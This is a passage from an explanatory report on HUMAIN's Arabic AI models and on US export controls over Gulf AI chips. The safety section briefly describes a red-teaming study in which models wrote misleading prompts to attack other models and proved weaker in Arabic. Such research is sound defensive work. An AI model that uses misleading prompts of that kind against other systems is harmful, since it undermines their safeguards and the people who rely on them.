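ALLaM 34B still seems to be the newest version with a public record. LM Market Cap, a site that tracks models, counted four publicly documented variants in April 2026 and found no published weights (the parameters needed to run a model) for the 70B version. Researchers can download a 7B version trained from scratch, which HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview* page describes as SDAIA's work. Little can be inferred from its results about the much larger model in the chatbot.

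No independent ranking of ALLaM 34B against the leading models of 2026 appears to be public. Testing may soon become easier, because HUMAIN and Microsoft agreed in August 2026 to offer ALLaM models through Microsoft Foundry, a platform for developers (Al-Eqtisadiah, *HUMAIN and Microsoft Integrate ALLaM Into the AI Ecosystem* (2026, in Arabic)). ALLaM also has regional competition. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presented three new Arabic models from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi.

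The humain-m3 model is a better guide than ALLaM to where HUMAIN's models stand. HUMAIN (2026) announced it at the Leap conference on 3 September. HUMAIN commissioned the Shanghai company MiniMax to develop it from MiniMax's own open model, MiniMax-M3, with further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. It has 428 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion for each token, fewer than ALLaM 34B has in total. Developers can try it on HUMAIN Node, the company's platform for running models.

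humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3 "Naturalizes" in Saudi Arabia* (2026, in Chinese) gave the comparison: 87.34% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.30% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with humain-m3 first on five of the seven tests. It also beat the original MiniMax-M3 by 9 points. HUMAIN published these scores itself, and they don't include Anthropic's Fable 5, which had come out in June.

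If the scores are right, Arabic training still helps weaker starting models a great deal, but it now gives a lead of only about two points over the best general-purpose models. The reported scores don't include ALLaM, so they don't show how far it trails, but HUMAIN would have had little reason to commission humain-m3 if ALLaM had been close. The new model also fits the lesson of the 2024 paper, since MiniMax produced it within three months of releasing the model it is built on.

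MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches 428B-Parameter Arabic AI Model With Minimax* reported that HUMAIN plans to release the model's weights. Working with a Chinese partner is awkward for HUMAIN because it needs American export licenses. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) described the deal as a sign of deepening AI ties with China.

### Other products

HUMAIN has expanded well beyond its chatbot, with products that include Humain One, software for companies, and a line of computers called Horizon (Arab News). In September 2026 it invested an undisclosed sum in Arabic.AI, a translation and document company founded in the UAE. Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026) lists the first joint projects as a translation system, a tool for digitizing archives, and AI agents that check and draft contracts. These seem a sensible use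 of Arabic expertise, because they depend more on local documents and customers than on having the strongest model.

HUMAIN announced more ambitious plans in November 2026. Alhamawi (2026) reported in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* that the world's largest open-weight model would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. With 3 trillion parameters, it would be about seven times the size of humain-m3. However, making a model available in the kingdom is much easier than training one there, and MiniMax developed the largest model HUMAIN has released so far. HUMAIN+, apparently a learning platform for students and executives, is due in 2027.

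### The case for a national model

HUMAIN argues that generative AI has underserved more than 400 million Arabic speakers and 2 billion Muslims. According to The American Bazaar, the company says its chatbot understands "Islamic culture, values, and heritage". SDAIA's researchers made a related argument in 2024, warning that models trained mainly on English could erode regional identities. The concern has some merit, because a model can write perfect Arabic and still give advice on inheritance or marriage that assumes American law and customs.

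The more practical argument is that a government running its own copy of a model doesn't risk losing access to it. In June 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, a US export-control order suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its release, and global service resumed only in July. Wallstreetcn also cited a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 184 government-backed projects for national AI in 67 countries by mid-2026. humain-m3 would avoid that risk even though MiniMax built it, because nobody can withdraw the weights once HUMAIN holds them, but it would still run on chips that need American approval.

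### Safety testing and limits on content

Published safety evidence is limited. SDAIA's 2024 paper lists adversarial testing among the team's tasks but doesn't report the results in detail. It does report a test of how well models avoid repeating common falsehoods in Arabic, on which ALLaM 70B scored 38.4% and Qwen2 72B scored 47.7%. There is little evidence on the 34B model beyond Nacar's handful of prompts. HUMAIN released the preview of humain-m3 before finishing the model's safety training, which it plans to complete before publishing the weights.

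Safety results in English can't substitute for results in Arabic. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), some models wrote misleading prompts for others, and a jury of models judged the replies. Across more than 24,000 exchanges, the tested models were consistently more vulnerable in Arabic than in English, both when answering questions and when summarizing.

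Even less is known about how ALLaM handles politics and religion. Before the launch, Ismail (2025) reported in *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model* that ALLaM "integrates cultural and political safeguards". HUMAIN has not published what these safeguards cover. They could make ALLaM decline to insult a religion, or decline to discuss the record of the crown prince, who chairs the company. Worry about political censorship is reasonable because Saudi courts have imprisoned people for critical posts on social media. humain-m3 may raise a second problem if it has kept any refusals that MiniMax trained into the base model to satisfy Chinese rules.

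There seems to be no systematic public study of how HUMAIN Chat answers such questions, so whether it censors heavily is unclear. Researchers could find out fairly easily by asking HUMAIN Chat and several foreign chatbots the same questions about Saudi politics, religious minorities and women's rights, in Arabic and in English, and comparing what each refuses to answer or leaves out. Testing the downloadable 7B model would not be enough, because HUMAIN can add filters and hidden instructions to the chatbot at any time without changing the model.

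## US export controls and the dispute over Gulf computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides how many of the American chips HUMAIN orders can be shipped to Saudi Arabia. Its best-known authorization for HUMAIN covers the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, while the company plans to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs. Approval for the rest depends on whether officials think Saudi data centers would strengthen American influence or let Chinese companies get around US export controls.

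### How a license works

The exporter, such as Nvidia or a server manufacturer, normally applies for the license and names the buyer and the intended users. BIS reviews the application with other departments. In 2024 it published criteria for approving foreign data centers in advance, so that they could receive repeated shipments. The agencies would consider an operator's compliance record, its ties to American and foreign companies, its plan for protecting the technology and its willingness to admit US inspectors, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host government also had to give assurances. HUMAIN was approved through a different process, but officials probably considered similar factors.

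The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to an export license. It has not published HUMAIN's conditions, but its January 2026 rule on sales to China gives examples. Under that rule, buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and applicants must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States.

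The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officers to inspect goods and check whether buyers comply with export controls. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was about 25 checks per country across all controlled products, from aircraft parts to chips. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average.

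The bureau has been losing staff while its work has grown. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from spring 2026, found that BIS had 19% fewer employees than in 2024. Several people told Bloomberg that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler insisted on being able to veto nearly every license. A person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control had caused a backlog. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the failure to invest in BIS "penny-wise and pound-foolish". Most of the bureau's latest budget increase is for enforcement, so inspections may improve sooner than licensing.

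### From the diffusion rule to private terms

Exporting advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia required a US license before HUMAIN existed. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls beyond China to other countries where it saw a risk of diversion, as Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* explains. Diversion means passing controlled chips, or remote access to them, to users the rules are meant to exclude. The controls cover Saudi Arabia because it is in country group D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise missile technology concerns.

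In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader AI diffusion rule. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule would have capped the number of chips most countries could import, although approved data center operators could have exceeded the cap.

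The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia announced its first deal with HUMAIN the same day. Without the ceilings, HUMAIN could conceivably order several hundred thousand chips. But BIS kept enforcing the older requirement for Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN still needed licenses.

The administration instead negotiated confidential terms with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's head during Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the terms were stricter than the ceilings and had "threaded the needle". She may be right, but nobody outside the negotiations can verify her claim.

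### What the 35,000 covers

The US Commerce Department announced HUMAIN's authorization on 19 November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42 to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the two companies share this allowance, but Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) confirmed that each gets the full amount.

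The limit is on computing power, so HUMAIN could buy more than 35,000 chips if they were weaker, or fewer if they were stronger. The approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce did not describe them, saying only that BIS was discussing them with both companies and would monitor compliance.

HUMAIN doesn't need an export license for the chips it wants to install in American data centers, but its near-term plans for Saudi Arabia may already exceed the limit. Those plans include 18,000 GB300s for the project with xAI, 13,000 AMD GPUs, 6,000 B300s and 21,000 Vera Rubins, or 58,000 chips in all. About 15,000 of the Vera Rubins are for an American customer that might obtain its own license. Without them, the total is still about 43,000.

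HUMAIN therefore probably needs further authorization by 2027, unless its suppliers already have it. BIS generally keeps individual licenses confidential, so they could have it without a public announcement. But a year after the approval, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) still gave 35,000 as the authorized number.

The US Commerce Department authorized sales of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That is 25 times HUMAIN's allowance, but the chips are not equivalent, because the policy opened sales of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than the GB300. Government records also list the approvals as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

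### The UAE's easier access

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into country group A:5, whose members get easier access to controlled technology. Hancock reported that Saudi Arabia still lacked that status in September. The bureau's official list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, does not include Saudi Arabia anywhere in Group A.

Although the UAE has A:5 status, only government agencies and approved companies can receive advanced AI chips without a license under the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) names G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies including Amazon and xAI among those approved. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approved status.

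The exemption for Emirati government agencies excludes government-owned corporations, so an identical rule for Saudi Arabia would not automatically exempt HUMAIN. BIS would have to approve the company by name. If BIS also required American ownership, PIF and Aramco would have to give up control of HUMAIN, which the crown prince chairs.

Mohammed Soliman, who is also a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, told Hancock that HUMAIN is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement". But Aramco's purchase in November kept the company under Saudi state control. A few American minority shareholders might make HUMAIN more popular in Washington, but they would not meet the condition BIS set for G42.

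### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips.

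The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule against this practice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center providing a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

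The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relayed an estimate that 12 million equals about 750 of Nvidia's older H100s. HUMAIN's newer chips are more powerful, so a few hundred would reach the limit while using less than 1 MW.

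That is still enough to adapt an existing model. For example, MiniMax's extra Arabic training for humain-m3 took roughly 1.4 × 10^23 operations (about a trillion tokens, with 23 billion parameters active per token). At 40% efficiency, 750 H100s could do this in about five days. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years, so the rule makes it hard to train a leading model on rented chips.

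Linked data centers count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

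HUMAIN has not announced a Chinese tenant, so it should lose little expected business. But some of its customers rent computing to others, and the rule covers indirect access, so HUMAIN and its suppliers will need to know who uses the chips through Together AI or AWS. HUMAIN may also need a license if it lets MiniMax use its chips above the threshold, even for an Arabic model that HUMAIN commissioned.

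### Why the United States sells to the Gulf

The Trump administration mainly argues that Gulf states will build AI systems anyway, and that the United States benefits if they use American technology. In its annual report, BIS called Saudi Arabia and the UAE "key military allies" that could buy chips under strong security conditions. Commerce promised in its 2025 statement to keep supporting exports of American AI technology to both countries.

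The choice of chip supplier can last for years, because a Saudi company that builds all its software for Nvidia would find it costly to move to Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the approvals as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for regulating AI cooperation.

Gulf governments also offer money and electricity. The UAE promised to match its own data center spending with investment in American AI infrastructure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security highlighted this commitment when it relaxed the rules. HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI served a similar purpose, though it did not bring Saudi Arabia A:5 status.

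The claim about American technology is strongest for hardware. HUMAIN's announced chip suppliers are all American, but its largest Arabic model is built on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Saudi Arabia can therefore depend on Nvidia for chips while spreading Chinese models across the region.

### Could China supply the chips instead?

Refusing a license would mostly cost American companies sales if Huawei could fill HUMAIN's orders instead, but Huawei probably couldn't have done so in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. HUMAIN's plan for 600,000 GPUs over three years would have required about 200,000 a year, and Nvidia's chips are more powerful than Huawei's.

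Chinese production has probably grown since then, but Chinese companies still want American chips. The Commerce Department's approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If China's largest technology companies have reason to buy abroad, Huawei is unlikely to have hundreds of thousands of good chips to spare for Riyadh. It could still supply a smaller project, perhaps at a discount, which might be enough for Saudi negotiators to cite as an alternative.

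Saudi Arabia also has ties to China that a promise about chips would not end. In 2024 Prosperity7, the venture capital fund of HUMAIN's co-owner Aramco, invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, which Commerce later put on its Entity List of restricted companies. In its 2025 statement, Commerce did not mention a commitment by HUMAIN to avoid Chinese suppliers. The confidential terms may include one, which would be consistent with HUMAIN's purchases so far. But a ban on Huawei equipment would not by itself prevent HUMAIN from cooperating with a company such as MiniMax.

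### Can inspectors prevent diversion?

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center business, is accused of using subsidiaries to move Nvidia chips to China.

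These cases involve Southeast Asia rather than Saudi Arabia. Unlike a trading company with an unknown owner, HUMAIN has a few large sites and much to lose from being cut off. Inspectors can count server racks and compare serial numbers, and a missing block of several thousand chips would be hard to hide. Inspection looks like a workable way to detect physical theft if BIS has the staff to do it.

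Remote use is harder to police because a rack looks the same whether a Saudi bank or a Chinese military contractor is using it, and a Chinese company could rent time through a subsidiary or a reseller. Site visits alone would miss this easier form of diversion, so inspectors also need customer records, proof of ownership and logs of who used which chips. BIS now requires data centers to investigate their customers' ownership, but it relies heavily on what the operators report. The need for access to records is therefore the strongest argument for strict terms.

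### Model weights, attack and surveillance

Running an advanced model in Saudi Arabia requires storing a copy of its weights there. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal them, including bribing staff and gaining physical access to the machines. A foreign government that controls the building, the police and the work permits has more opportunities to do this than an ordinary hacker.

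Developers can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights, using their own staff or keeping their best models at home. AWS would manage its own chips in Riyadh, so HUMAIN's employees might have little access. But these protections now depend more on the companies, because BIS removed the special export category for model weights when it formally withdrew the diffusion rule in November 2026. The government can still intervene in other ways, as it did in June when it ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5.

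A missile or drone could also destroy computing capacity that American companies rely on, as the March strikes on AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain showed. The problem is smaller while HUMAIN runs less than 100 MW, but it would become more serious if xAI or another leading developer did a large share of its training there.

Human rights groups are concerned about the buyer itself. Human Rights Watch's *The Man Who Bought the World* (2024) linked PIF and its chairman, the crown prince, to serious abuses. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent after he obtained information about users critical of the kingdom. More computing power would make it easier to search calls, messages and video for dissent.

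Defenders of the sales can fairly reply that surveillance doesn't require 35,000 of the newest chips. Saudi agencies could use smaller systems and downloadable models, so refusing HUMAIN a license would not stop them. This point supports banning certain uses more than it supports ignoring the issue. Commerce has not disclosed whether HUMAIN's license restricts surveillance, and a ban would be hard to enforce inside a state security agency.

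### Who gains leverage as the data centers grow

For now, the United States has most of the leverage. HUMAIN has permission for only a fraction of the chips it wants, and each new generation of chips gives Washington another opportunity to set conditions. In the November rule, BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Installed chips would keep working after a cutoff but would become outdated within a few years.

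Saudi Arabia's bargaining position would improve if HUMAIN completed several gigawatts of data centers. American companies with servers and revenue in the kingdom would then have reasons to oppose a cutoff, and they would find it difficult to replace Saudi electricity quickly. The UAE's experience suggests that each side can have leverage over the other. The UAE obtained easier access to chips after promising investment and helping the United States during the war with Iran, but Washington still required the UAE's leading AI company to become American.

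Approving chips in stages seems the best way to preserve American leverage, because officials can judge HUMAIN's conduct before approving more. But it makes financing harder, since lenders to a 250 MW data center want to know that its chips will arrive. A general exemption would solve the financing problem but give up much of the control that officials cite to defend the sales.

### Congress and Nvidia after November 2026

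Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 and returned on 23 November. While he was gone, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts, focus more on end-use checks and announce fewer large deals. Soliman thought the agreements would survive but slow down without Huang. Huang's return removes the main reason to expect Nvidia to be less enthusiastic, but the pressure for stricter compliance remains. Huang has acknowledged that smugglers are getting chips into China, according to Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026).

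The upheaval probably affected Washington more than Nvidia's relations with Riyadh. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the November rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction. Treasury officials had pressed for action for about a year, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick worried about trade tensions with China, according to Axios reporting that Inquisitr summarized. The rule was therefore more than a response to Huang's resignation, though the timing suggests that the attention hastened it.

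Members of Congress also used the moment to press for chip bills. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass them, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defense act. Hancock listed three candidates in mid-November:

- The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. It would affect HUMAIN most directly, and would help inspectors detect smuggling but not remote use.
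- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to countries such as China, so its direct effect on Saudi Arabia would be small.
- The MATCH Act mainly concerns chipmaking equipment, which HUMAIN does not buy.

The House had already passed a separate Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. It would give Commerce clear authority over foreigners' cloud access to controlled chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate version's sponsors include Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden (Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The November rule partly achieves the same aim through conditions on the chips, but a later administration could withdraw it more easily than it could undo a law.
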